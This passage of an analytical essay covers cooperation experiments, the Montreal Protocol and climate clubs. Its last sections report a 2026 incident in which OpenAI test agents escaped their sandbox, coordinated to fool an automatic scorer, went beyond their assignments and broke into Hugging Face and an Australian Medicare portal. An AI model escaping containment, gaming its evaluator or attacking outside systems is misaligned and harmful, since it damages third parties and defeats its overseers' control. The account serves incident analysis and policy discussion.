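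If the threshold is equally likely to be any number from 100 to 200, each additional chip within that range cuts the chance of disaster by one percentage point. That is worth €0.15 to the buyer, and the chip also pays €0.05, so the buyer gets back €0.20 for €1. But all ten players benefit, so the chip is worth €2 to the group. Each player therefore wants the others to buy expensive chips but has no reason to buy any, which makes the game a prisoner's dilemma. Yet if everyone bought all 20 chips, each would go home with €30, including €20 that Barrett and Dannenberg had set aside for each player to cover losses, compared with €16 if nobody bought any.

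The switch from one game to the other comes at a definite point. Let W be the width of the range of possible thresholds, X the loss to each player, c the price of a dear chip and b the payment that each player receives for it. One more chip lowers the chance of the loss by 1/W, so a player gains by buying it when X/W + b is at least c. Cooperation can therefore hold if

W ≤ X/(c − b).

With the experiment's numbers, this limit is 15/0.95, or about 15.8. A range of 145 to 155 has a width of 10, which is within the limit, and a range of 140 to 160 has a width of 20, which exceeds it.

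| Chips needed | Groups certain to avoid the loss | Players who bought at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145–155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140–160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135–165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100–200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

The six groups that fell short in the 145–155 game still had at least a 30 per cent chance of avoiding catastrophe. Beyond the limit, catastrophe was almost certain, although players bought more chips than the theory predicted. In the 100–200 game, most players bought either no chips or only the ten cheap ones.

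A player who is unsure of the threshold may be tempted to withhold a chip, because he can hope that it will make no difference. Uncertainty about the size of the loss does not create this temptation. Suppose players know they need 150 chips, but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20. A player who withholds one expensive chip saves €0.95 and loses at least €10. Players do have reason to withhold chips if the expected loss is too small to justify contributing, as it was for Milinski's groups with a 10 per cent risk.

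Scientists may learn more about a threshold as they approach it, so Hurlstone and colleagues tested whether a warning halfway through the game would help. Groups that knew only that the threshold lay between $0 and $240 contributed $101 on average, and three of the ten reached $120, the middle of the range. Other groups started with the same range but learned after five rounds that the threshold lay between $84 and $156, and four of the ten reached $120. When the warning narrowed the range to $108–$132, seven of the ten did. With so few groups, the difference between three and seven could be due to chance, though the narrow warning clearly raised contributions in the second half of the game. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrow warning contributed the $132, or $22 a player, that would have guaranteed their safety.

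For AI, the threshold might be the level of capability beyond which people can no longer control a system. Nobody knows where that threshold lies, or even the odds of its lying at any given level. *On the Provision of Public Goods* (2015) observes that players in the earlier experiments always knew the probability distribution. It also cites evidence that the less sure people are about the size of a shared resource, the more they tend to overestimate it and take too much. Developers unsure how much risky development is safe might make the same mistake.

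Tests for dangerous capabilities could serve as early warnings, but they would have to locate the threshold quite precisely. Barrett and Dannenberg caution that climate warnings may fail, raise false alarms or come too late to act on, and tests of AI models could go wrong in the same ways. A vague warning would still be better than none, since Hurlstone and colleagues report that people contribute more when they face an uncertain threshold than when they face no threshold.

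### Choosing and expelling partners

The collective-risk games give players no way to leave a free rider. In other experiments, players can leave free riders, and contributions rise sharply. In *Voluntary Association in Public Goods Experiments*, Page, Putterman and Unel (2005) had groups of four play 20 rounds. Each player began a round with 10 experimental dollars, and every dollar put into the group account paid 40 cents to each member. Each dollar contributed therefore left the group 60 cents better off in total, but the giver 60 cents worse off. Players in fixed groups gave an average of 3.8 dollars a round.

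In other sessions, players learned after every three rounds how much each of the 15 other people in the room had given, and could pay a small fee to rank them as partners. The computer then grouped people who had ranked each other highly. Average contributions rose to 7.0 dollars. Generous players ended up together, and selfish ones had a reason to give more so they could join them. Allowing players to reduce one another's earnings raised contributions about as much, to 7.1 dollars, but left them with less money because both the punisher and the punished lost earnings.

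In *Cooperation under the threat of expulsion in a public goods experiment*, Cinyabuguma, Page and Putterman (2005) let players permanently expel a member of their group if at least half the members voted to do so. Sixteen players each received 10 experimental dollars a round for 15 rounds, and every dollar contributed paid 20 cents to each of them. Without expulsion, contributions fell from 67 per cent of the players' money in the first round to 8 per cent in the last. In the first sessions with expulsion, contributions began at 83 per cent and reached almost 98 per cent by round 12. The groups expelled 4.5 people on average, always starting with the lowest contributor. In sessions where players went through the expulsion game a second time, they expelled an average of only 1.25.

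The threat of expulsion worked because an expelled player lost most of his earnings. If all 16 players gave their full 10 dollars, each earned 32 dollars a round. A player who kept his money while the others gave theirs would earn 40. If they then voted him out, he received only 5 dollars a round and no share of the group's account, so gaining 8 dollars in one round could cost him 27 in each later round.

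Control over who joins a group matters as much as the power to expel members. Cinyabuguma and colleagues point to a 1999 experiment by Ehrhart and Keser in which anyone could join any group. Free riders followed the cooperative players, and little cooperation survived. In *Endogenous Group Formation*, Ahn, Isaac and Salmon (2008) compared rules for entering and leaving groups and found that the rules significantly affected behavior. In *Starting small toward voluntary formation of efficient large groups in public goods*, Charness and Yang (2014) let groups exclude members, or merge if both sides agreed. Contributions were very high, partly because players gained more in larger groups.

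All these experiments depend on making the good excludable. Cinyabuguma and colleagues acknowledge that expulsion does not work for goods such as national defence and clean air. Suppose that in their experiment an expelled player still received 20 cents for every dollar the group contributed. If the other 15 gave all their money, he would get 30 dollars from their account and keep his own 5, for a total of 35. He would be better off than if he were still in the group and paying his share, when he would earn 32.

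In the game with groups of four, each dollar contributed produced $1.60 for the group. If that $1.60 were instead split among all 16 people in the room, everyone would get 10 cents, whichever group they were in, and players would gain nothing from choosing generous partners. AI developers could form a club that shares safety tools and expel a reckless member, but that member would still benefit from the others' restraint and could still endanger them.

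A group could instead agree to punish free riders wherever they are. *The Choice of Institutions to Solve Cooperation Problems* (Dannenberg and Gallier, 2019) surveys experiments in which people choose their own rules. People cooperate more under rules they have chosen than under rules imposed on them. But many never adopt the rules that would help them, mainly because the rules are expensive to run, still leave room for free riding, or take time to learn. Dannenberg and Gallier say that unresolved problems such as climate change often have these features, so they do not conclude that letting people choose is better than enforcing rules from outside.

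### The same games played by AI agents

AI agents are programs that use a language model to act on their own, and they have begun to work in teams. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) at the company General Reasoning trained a model to work in organisations of up to nine agents, all copies of the same model, which earned a single shared reward for what the organisation achieved. The researchers then had versions of the model from ten points in its training play cooperation games that it had not trained on.

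Agents rewarded for collective success did not contribute reliably in a public-goods game without punishment. They gave about half their tokens early in training, 81 per cent at step 100, 31 per cent at step 150 and about half again by step 200. They always began the games generously, much like the students, but from step 150 onwards no agent gave anything in the final round of 71 per cent of the games. When Zarov and colleagues added a punishment stage, the agents became reliable contributors, giving between 94 and 97 per cent at every point in training.

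In a stag hunt with eight agents, the hunt succeeded only if at least six chose the stag, while any agent that chose the hare was guaranteed four tokens. The share choosing the stag fell from 98 to 56 per cent over training. The agents wrote more about the safety of the guaranteed tokens and their doubts about what the others would do, but their reasoning did not become more selfish. Training therefore seems to have weakened their trust in one another rather than their willingness to cooperate.

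In another game, which comes closer to the problem of global public goods, eight agents in two teams each divided tokens between themselves, their own team, attacks on the other team and a pool that benefited all eight. The share of tokens that went to attacks fell from 56 per cent early in training to about 2 per cent between steps 150 and 165. But the agents kept most of the tokens they no longer used for attacks or gave them to their own team, and the common pool never received more than 1 per cent.

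The agents cooperated without punishment in a fishing game. They asked for roughly the sustainable quota, the stock never collapsed, and no agent reported another to an authority, though they had that option. But they were told the quota, so like the students who knew how many chips they needed, they had a clear figure to coordinate on.

### From students and language models to states and companies

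Barrett and Dannenberg's formula depends on the size of the loss relative to the price of preventing it, so multiplying every amount by a billion changes nothing in the formula, although people might behave differently when more than €40 is at stake. If the loss in their game were €150 instead of €15, the limit would rise from 15.8 to about 158, and players would face a coordination problem even if the threshold could lie anywhere between 100 and 200.

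This is a serious argument for optimism about AI, because human extinction would be an enormous loss compared with what developers would give up by being cautious. But each developer acts on its own estimate of the expected loss, and that estimate will be small if it thinks catastrophe very unlikely or trusts itself to avoid it, whereas the players in the laboratory all faced the same loss and knew it.

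The players were also more alike than states and companies are. Most had equal money and the same choices, whereas a leading AI developer would give up far more by holding back than a company with no prospect of building such a system. Milinski told IPS News that real climate negotiations are much more complicated than his game. His later paper *Extortionate strategies dominate the climate change game* reports an experiment slightly closer to them, in which 18 players formed six "countries" of three. A negotiator who answers to voters or shareholders may have less freedom to make up for someone else's shortfall than a student spending his own €40.

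Hurlstone and colleagues criticise Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment because its players made only one round of purchases, while countries can watch one another for years and adjust. The extra time may help countries build trust, but it may also let them fall behind and give up. The students in the experiment also could not lose more than the experimenters had given them.

For these reasons, comparisons between versions of a game are more informative than the success rates. Barrett and Dannenberg changed only the range of possible thresholds, and cooperation collapsed close to where their theory predicted. This is good evidence that uncertainty about a threshold can destroy cooperation even among people who would all gain from cooperating. We cannot infer from Milinski's results, however, that half of all attempts to prevent a catastrophe will fail.

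Experiments with language models are weaker evidence about governments, because the models' training data may include descriptions of these games and eight copies of one model are not eight independent states. The results bear more directly on how AI agents will behave when they work together. Even there, they come from a single model that Zarov and colleagues describe as less capable than the frontier, and its contributions without punishment rose and fell widely within 200 steps of training.

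## The Montreal Protocol: exclusion organised by a treaty

Manufacturers once put chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) into refrigerators, air conditioners, foams and aerosol sprays. CFCs drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone, a gas that shields people, animals and crops from ultraviolet radiation. They do the same damage wherever they escape, so a country that gives them up bears the whole cost but shares the benefit with the world. Players in the laboratory could exclude a free rider from the group's account, but nobody can exclude a country from the ozone layer's protection. The governments that adopted the Montreal Protocol in September 1987 instead excluded non-members from trade.

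### The rules

The first targets were modest. HMSO's *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990), the British government's edition of the original text, required each party to freeze its consumption of the main CFCs at the 1986 level, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and to 50 per cent from July 1998. The treaty defined consumption as production plus imports minus exports.

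The treaty could take effect only after at least 11 ratifications, from parties that together accounted for two-thirds of world consumption in 1986. Economists call this a minimum participation clause. It protects the first countries to ratify from having to cut back while their main competitors carry on. The parties met the condition in time for the treaty to enter into force on 1 January 1989.

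From 1990 parties had to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from countries outside the treaty. They also agreed to list products containing the chemicals and ban imports of those, and to consider banning goods made with CFCs but not containing them. Exports were harder to restrict, because the main producers were in rich countries that wanted to keep their customers. Under the 1987 text, rich parties could go on exporting to outsiders, but from 1993 they could no longer subtract those exports from their own consumption. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 to an outsider would count as having consumed 100 tonnes rather than 80, so the exports would use up part of its own allowance. The parties later replaced this rule with an outright export ban. Outsiders were exempt from the trade bans if they showed that they met the same limits as the parties, so a country could avoid the bans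 by limiting its use of CFCs, even if it didn't sign.

Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms per person a year could delay each step by ten years. In the 1987 text, the parties promised them technical help and undertook to facilitate subsidies, loans and other aid for switching to substitutes, but set up no fund for this. In 1990 they created the Multilateral Fund, through which richer countries pay for poorer ones to switch to other chemicals. A developing country that cannot comply because the money or technology has not arrived can notify the treaty's secretariat, and the other parties must then discuss its case before taking any action against it.

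The parties can also tighten the limits by speeding up the phase-out of a chemical that the treaty already covers. If they cannot reach consensus, a two-thirds majority is enough, and the decision binds every party, including those that voted against it. The current text of the *1987 Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1987), which includes changes up to 2018, sets CFC consumption in richer countries at zero from 1996, with exceptions for essential uses. New chemicals require an amendment, which each country must ratify separately. But a country that has not accepted the controls on a chemical counts as an outsider for trade in it, so the threat of exclusion applies again with each amendment.

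### What the treaty has achieved

By 2026 the parties had phased out 99.5 per cent of ozone-depleting substances, according to the Ozone Secretariat, which administers the treaty. The World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend* describes the Protocol as one of the few treaties that every country has ratified. Since about 2000, levels of these chemicals over Antarctica have fallen roughly a third of the way towards their level before the ozone hole appeared. The 2022 scientific assessment expected ozone to return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, if countries keep their current policies.

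The ozone layer's recovery is uneven from year to year. ABC Audio's *Ozone hole in 2026 is largest in a decade* (2026) attributes the size of that year's hole, 10.5 million square miles, to unusually strong polar winds. Paul Newman, who long led NASA's ozone research team, estimated that the hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if ozone-depleting chemicals had stayed at their peak levels.

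Universal membership has not ended free riding, because countries can still leave others to pay. allAfrica's *Kigali Amendment Faces Crucial Test As Countries Negotiate Funding* (2026) reports that the treaty's expert panel put the fund's needs for 2027–2029 at between $1.23 billion and $1.69 billion. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million, almost half of it left over from earlier years. That is 57 per cent of the panel's lowest figure. It is also 28 per cent less than the record $965 million for 2024–2026 reported in KT Press' *Kigali Climate Protocol Faces $1.7 Billion Funding Challenge and Unexplained Industrial Emissions* (2026). The Ozone Secretariat nevertheless describes the package as adequate.

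The treaty also has gaps in coverage, because its limits leave out chemicals that factories use up as raw material for other products. Reimann, Western and colleagues (2026) explain in *Continuing industrial emissions are delaying the recovery of the stratospheric ozone layer* that negotiators assumed only 0.5 per cent of this production would escape into the air. *Not restricted under the Montreal Protocol, feedstock emissions are delaying the recovery*, a summary from the International Institute of Refrigeration, gives their new projection as 3.6 per cent, enough to delay ozone recovery outside the polar regions by 6 to 11 years.

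Scientists can check countries' reports against measurements of the air. In 2018 they reported a rise in emissions of a banned CFC, and later traced much of it to eastern China. Reported and measured emissions now also differ for HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas that some chemical plants give off as a by-product. At the November 2026 meeting, the parties asked for more analysis and encouraged countries to share data voluntarily. They could not agree on the arrangements for new monitoring stations or on measures against illegal trade.

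### Why a fourth country stays and a fifth leaves

No world government or court can make states keep an agreement like this one. Barrett (1994), in *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements*, therefore asked which treaties countries would keep out of self-interest. A treaty is self-enforcing if no member gains by leaving and no outsider gains by joining.

Suppose cutting pollution costs a country 3.5 and brings every country, including itself, a benefit of 1. No country would act alone, since it would lose 2.5. Now suppose the countries that sign a treaty do whatever is best for them as a group. Three signatories would do nothing, because each would spend 3.5 to gain 3, but four would go ahead, because each would gain 4.

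| Signatories | What each signatory gets | What one of them would get by leaving |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 5 | 1.5 | 4 |
| 10 | 6.5 | 9 |

The fourth member stays because, if it left, the other three would give up and it would get nothing. A fifth member would leave because the other four would carry on, and it would get 4 without contributing instead of 1.5 as a member. The treaty therefore settles at four members, however many countries there are. With ten countries, it produces a total gain of 26 out of a possible 65, and with a hundred, 386 out of a possible 9,650.

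The number of countries in the stable treaty is the cost divided by the benefit, rounded up. *A Theory of International Cooperation* (Barrett 1998) used a model of this kind to test Olson's claim that only small groups cooperate fully. It found that three countries could be too many for some problems, while 200 could count as a small number for others. In the example, where the benefit is 1, if cutting pollution cost each country 1.5, two countries would be enough and a third would leave. If it cost 199.5, all 200 countries in a world of 200 would sign, but each would gain only 0.5. So in this model, nearly all countries join only when cooperation achieves little.

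A minimum participation clause deters free riders only if they believe the others would really give up on the treaty. Suppose ten countries agree that it will take effect only when all ten have ratified. If the clause holds, each country gets 6.5 by ratifying and nothing by refusing. But if one refuses, the other nine could still gain 5.5 each by rewriting the clause and going ahead, and the country that refused would then get 9. Other economists have found larger stable treaties in models where a departure leads to a long and costly delay before countries can reach a new agreement. But countries would have to believe that the delay would happen, even though all of them would gain by avoiding it.

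### Adding the trade bans

By this reasoning, the Montreal Protocol should have had only a few members or achieved very little. In *Environment and Statecraft* (2003), Barrett argued that the trade restrictions changed countries' incentives. To see how, suppose that in the ten-country example any two countries each earn 0.6 from trading with each other, and that signatories stop trading with outsiders.

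| Other countries that have joined | What a country gets by joining | What it gets by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | −3.1 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| 7 | 3.3 | 2.8 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 3.6 |

If only three others have joined the treaty, a country is worse off joining, because it would pay for its own cuts and lose its trade with the six countries outside. If seven others have joined, it would lose more trade by staying out than by joining, and joining becomes worthwhile. The last two countries then have a reason to follow. This is now a stag hunt, in which each country will join if it is sure that enough others will. A minimum participation clause is much more useful here, because if the treaty takes effect only after eight ratifications, no country can end up in a small treaty that cuts it off from most of its trade.

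The bans also avoided much of the second-order free riding that weakens ordinary boycotts. All the parties had to refuse the banned trade at the same time and under the same rule, so an outsider could not find another partner among them. The parties also had a selfish reason to keep the bans. Without them, outsiders could have made CFCs and sold them to members, taking business from the members' own chemical companies while the damage to the ozone layer continued.

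It is hard to measure how many countries joined because of the bans, since the threat worked best if nobody had to carry it out. South Korea, whose exporters stood to lose sales of refrigerators, cars and electronics, joined in 1992. China and India stayed out at first. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, after the parties had created the fund. The timing suggests that the fund mattered, but both countries also faced the bans, so it doesn't show that the fund would have been enough by itself.

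### Other reasons for the success

The United States, then the largest user of CFCs, had good reason to cut them whatever other countries did, so it was not in a prisoner's dilemma. In *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein cites government estimates that complying with the Protocol would cost the United States $21 billion. The benefits to Americans, mainly fewer deaths from skin cancer, would be worth $3,575 billion if everyone complied and $1,373 billion if the United States acted alone. The benefit estimates depend on how officials valued lives saved far into the future, but even if they were ten times too high, they would still favour acting alone.

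The industry was also small and had substitutes for CFCs to sell. DuPont alone made about a quarter of the world's CFCs. Once it expected limits at home, it had reason to want the same limits on its foreign rivals, and it could hope to profit from the substitutes. Users could switch to them without giving up refrigeration or air conditioning.

These advantages better explain why rich countries started the treaty than why everyone else joined. A poor country with few cases of skin cancer and a growing demand for refrigerators had much less to gain from cutting CFCs. Such countries probably joined mainly because of the trade bans, the ten-year delay and the fund.

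### Kyoto and the idea of a climate club

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 had none of the Montreal Protocol's trade restrictions. Its industrialised members were to cut greenhouse gas emissions to about 5 per cent below their 1990 level, on average, by 2008–2012, while developing countries had no binding targets. By Sunstein's figures, the treaty would have cost the United States $325 billion for a benefit of $12 billion, and the country never ratified it. Kyoto needed ratification by 55 countries, including industrialised ones responsible for at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions, so it could take effect in 2005 without the United States. A member that missed its target was supposed to make up the shortfall in the next period, plus an extra 30 per cent. Canada, whose emissions were far above its target, withdrew before this penalty could apply.

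The remedy that worked for CFCs is hard to copy for carbon dioxide, because almost every traded good takes energy to make. In *Climate Clubs* (2015), the economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader remedy. Members of his club would set a minimum domestic carbon price and put a uniform tariff on all imports from countries outside. He chose this over a tariff on the goods' carbon content because most emissions come from activities, such as generating electricity for homes, that a tax on traded carbon would miss.

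Nordhaus simulated 15 regions, carbon prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs of up to 10 per cent. Without a tariff, no club survived. With modest tariffs, most or all regions joined at the lower carbon prices, and he thought the approach could work up to about $50 a ton. At $100, membership was much harder to sustain. The ten-country example shows why. A country saves 2.5 by staying out, so a tariff that costs it 3 is enough to make it join. If the required cuts become more expensive and staying out saves 5, the same tariff is no longer enough.

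Unlike most sanctions, a small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it by forcing foreign sellers to lower their prices. Members then have a reason to punish outsiders even if they don't care about the climate. But Nordhaus's calculations left out retaliation. If outsiders respond with their own tariffs, punishing them becomes expensive for members, and a small club facing a large group of outsiders could lose more than the outsiders do. A uniform tariff would also conflict with existing trade law, which governments would have to change, and it would fall on poor countries that had contributed little to the problem. Retaliation and trade law are more serious obstacles for a new club than for one that already includes most of the world economy. The burden on poor countries would remain even then, unless the club also paid poorer members' costs, as the Montreal Protocol does.

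### When the danger itself holds the treaty together

A country that leaves a climate or ozone treaty makes the damage slightly worse. In *Climate Treaties and Approaching Catastrophes* (2013), Barrett considered a case where one country's departure could trigger a disaster. Suppose that each of the ten countries loses a further 20 unless all ten cut their pollution. If nine have done so, the tenth would save 2.5 by refusing but lose 20, so it cuts too. The same holds for the last of a hundred countries. The treaty then needs no trade ban and only has to assure each country that the others will act.

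The loss has to exceed what a country saves by not contributing. If each country lost only 2 in the catastrophe, the tenth would rather save its 2.5, and the treaty would shrink back to four members. Barrett also found that cooperation typically collapsed when the threshold was uncertain, as it did in his experiments with Dannenberg.

### Chips, private gains and an unknown threshold

Excluding outsiders is in some ways easier with AI than it was with CFCs. Any country with a chemical industry could make CFCs, but very few companies can make the most advanced AI chips, and only one, the Dutch company ASML, sells the machines that print the finest circuits on them. Training the most capable models also takes large data centres, which are easier to find than millions of leaking refrigerators. If the states that control the chip supply chain agreed not to supply outsiders, an outsider would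 struggle for years to find another source.

However, a chip ban would put pressure on countries that depend on others for chips, and the countries most able to impose it are home to many of the leading AI developers or allied to countries that are. In 1987 the United States had reason to limit its own CFCs before it tried to limit anyone else's. An AI treaty would need the leading countries to restrain their own companies first, and a trade ban by weaker countries is unlikely to make them do so.

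Private gains are also a much larger obstacle for AI than they were for CFCs. CFC producers gave up a modest profit and could sell substitutes, while governments and companies hope that advanced AI will bring them great wealth and military power. Suppose the cost of restraint in the ten-country example were 9.5 instead of 3.5. All ten countries would still gain 0.5 each from full cooperation. But a country that stayed out while the other nine joined would save 8.5 and lose only 5.4 in trade. To persuade it to join, trade with each partner would have to be worth about 0.95 rather than 0.6. A safer kind of AI that was nearly as profitable would reduce the cost of restraint, as substitutes did for CFCs.

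Nobody knows how much AI capability is safe, so an AI treaty cannot rely on fear of crossing a known threshold to keep countries in it. The Montreal Protocol did not need a known threshold, because a country outside it would lose trade whether or not its own CFCs noticeably affected the ozone layer. In principle, a strong enough chip ban could do the same for AI, but governments would have to take the danger seriously enough to impose it.

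They would also have to decide what to limit. The negotiators who exempted raw materials from the ozone treaty thought the leaks would be trivial, and an AI treaty that exempted smaller training runs would rely on a similar guess about how dangerous those runs can become. The parties to the ozone treaty have had time to correct mistakes. They first planned to halve CFC use, then moved to a full phase-out as the evidence improved. If an AI treaty set its first limit too high, a catastrophe could happen before its members agreed on a lower one.

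## The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 and the people outside the deal

No treaty like the Montreal Protocol restrains AI developers, so outsiders depend largely on each developer's own precautions. In July 2026 those precautions failed at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, when AI agents it was testing escaped their isolated environment and broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The harm was local and far short of a global catastrophe, but Hugging Face, like the residents downwind of the factory, had no part in the decision that harmed it.

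### How the agents got out

OpenAI reconstructed the events in its *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. A research model that OpenAI never meant to release did most of the damage, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a commercial model running with reduced safeguards, did the rest.

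OpenAI had several chances to stop this earlier. In May, agents in training began leaving one another notes in a shared software store, and by 26 May some had used the store to reach the internet. An internal team noticed some of this around then. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm, which staff traced to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call responders advised that the run did not need to be stopped. On 5 July, OpenAI discovered that agents had taken control of the store and shut the store down. It resumed its cyber tests on 7 July, and the next day agents were on the internet again.

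OpenAI then gave access to three researchers from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart exchanged over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. The researchers had to rely heavily on AI tools to read the records, so the counts are approximate.

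In July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers to the test, but Wijk and colleagues concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. Many had tasks that were impossible because of mistakes in the test, and they looked for a way to fool the scorer. They joined the attack even though they recognised that it was outside their assignments. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. The agents therefore cooperated well, but only within their own group.

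Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and gained administrator-level access to part of its systems. They downloaded four private code repositories, copied some private data and put part of that data on public pages. They also got into systems belonging to users of two other companies' services.

### What Hugging Face could have done

Hugging Face had not agreed to the test and could not see it. OpenAI was a customer, but closing its account would not have kept the agents out, because they got in partly with login details that other users had left exposed online. Hugging Face could have refused to deal with strangers, but its business is to let people share models and data.

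Hugging Face could defend itself during the attack, but it did not know who the attacker was. According to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, Hugging Face still did not know when it reported the intrusion to law enforcement. It announced the break-in on 16 July. The next day OpenAI contacted the company as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.

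On 19 July, activity in OpenAI's internal systems set off its alarms. A day later its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored elsewhere, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same incident. Hugging Face therefore learned which partner it might want to leave only a week after the attack ended.

By then, leaving would not have recovered the data or the staff time. At most, it could have discouraged a repeat, and only if OpenAI valued the account more than its tests. Clément Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent. OpenAI's paying customers had no obvious reason to leave either, because the company reported no effect on their data or its products.

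Concern for its reputation may still have influenced OpenAI's response. The company invited outside investigators, published a long report and, on 25 July, stopped all training and use of the research model. It later paused other training. These steps helped to prevent further harm, but OpenAI made the decisions itself, after the break-in.

### Twelve weeks without knowing

An earlier break-in stayed hidden for much longer. On 18 June (early on 19 June in eastern Australia), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance, and retrieved some files that were not public. OpenAI said it had found no sign that the agent had read patients' records.

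Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response to the breach from emails and texts tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, during a review of past tests and training runs. The company told Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September by emailing a public address for security tips. Agency staff first saw the email the following afternoon, and the prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

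Australia could not have punished OpenAI during those twelve weeks by ending its dealings with the company, because a party cannot leave a partner over conduct it does not know about. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles met Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, about a week before the company notified the government.

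OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised at a parliamentary hearing in Sydney on 6 October. According to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*, he agreed that the breach might have gone undiscovered if OpenAI had not sent its email. Any sanction against OpenAI therefore depended on information from OpenAI itself. Kwon said the company had waited because it wanted more facts, and would now tell those affected even when it had only partial information. By the time of the hearing, it had notified more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents.

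Kwon also suggested that Australian organisations invest more in protecting their websites. That may be sensible, since criminals can use agents too, but it means outsiders pay for protection against tests that benefit them little.

Even once Australia knew, it had reasons to stay. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* (2026) reports that the government was keen to attract investment from American AI companies. In November, Marles argued that Australia could not run away from the technology and had to engage with its developers. Much like the partners in the earlier worked example, the government would have given up a valuable relationship by leaving, without removing the danger.

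Changing suppliers would not have offered much safety either. The Decoder reports that Anthropic, a rival developer, had also disclosed cases of its agents escaping test environments to cheat on tasks, and that METR had documented dozens more incidents across all the major AI companies.

### Lawsuits and reporting duties

On 29 September the non-profit Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI in a California state court. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI sued by safety group over autonomous hack of Hugging Face* reports that LASST wants a court order that would bar OpenAI's agents from entering other people's systems without permission and force the company to change its development practices. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

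By seeking such an order, LASST is trying to supply a public good. The order would protect everyone the agents might otherwise harm, while LASST bears the burden of the case. LASST also has to explain how the break-in injured it. It says it had to divert resources from its normal work to educate regulators and the public. A court may not accept that as an injury. If it doesn't, other outsiders who were exposed to the risk but suffered no direct damage would probably find it hard to sue too.

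Australian police had opened no investigation by November because nobody had formally reported a crime. Stanciuc's *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach* (2026) reports that the government will instead create an AI safety regulator and require companies to report hacks. But the 18 recommendations it accepted on 10 November are more tentative. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes a recommendation that the government "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting", and another possibility is a criminal offence of failing to prevent such incidents. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. In late November the government still planned to legislate in 2027, according to Information Age's *AI making foreign interference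 'faster, cheaper', Wong warns*.

Without such a law, a company might do better by staying silent. Suppose that reporting a breach would lower its profits by 5. If it says nothing, there is a 10 per cent chance that someone finds out, which would lower them by 20, so silence has an expected cost of only 2. A fine for concealment would have to exceed 30 to make reporting the better choice, because the company would pay it only one time in ten. Protecting companies that report promptly could also work. If this protection reduced the loss from reporting to 1, the company would report even without a fine. HeadTopics reports that Australia is expected to offer some protection of this kind.

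A reporting duty applies only to what the company has found. If OpenAI had told Australia about the Medicare breach on 12 August, the government would have known four weeks sooner, but still almost eight weeks after the agent got in. A duty to report could even discourage companies from searching for incidents, because a company that doesn't search has nothing to report and avoids the expense. OpenAI said its review of past incidents was costing more than $500,000 a day. The law would therefore also have to require companies to monitor their agents and keep records.

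METR wants independent researchers to investigate the most serious incidents, or at least to review the companies' own investigations. Its work at OpenAI suggests how this might work. Wijk and colleagues took no payment, though they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI shared over a thousand unredacted records, but it set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published report.

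The researchers stand by their conclusions but acknowledge that in some drafting decisions they considered the risk that a harsh report would discourage AI companies from inviting outside investigators. Partner choice favours the developer here, because it can pick investigators it finds agreeable. A regulator with a legal right to enter would not need an invitation.

### When compensation works and when it fails

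Making developers pay for the harm they cause gives them a reason to protect people they have no dealings with. Hugging Face can estimate the cost of rebuilding servers and replacing credentials, and OpenAI can afford to pay it. If OpenAI expected to pay for all such damage, it would weigh that cost against the value of its tests.

But the developer also has to expect that the victim will find out. Suppose a breach does $2 million of harm, and the victim has a one in ten chance of discovering it and proving who was responsible. The developer then expects to pay only $200,000. A court could correct this by awarding ten times the damage when a victim does prove responsibility, but the developer is less likely to be able to pay the larger award.

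A court cannot collect more than a company has. Suppose a test is worth $10 million to a developer that could pay at most $5 billion in compensation, and that victims always find out who harmed them.

| Chance of harm | Size of the harm | Expected harm | Compensation the developer expects to pay | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | $1 million | $1 million | Runs the test |
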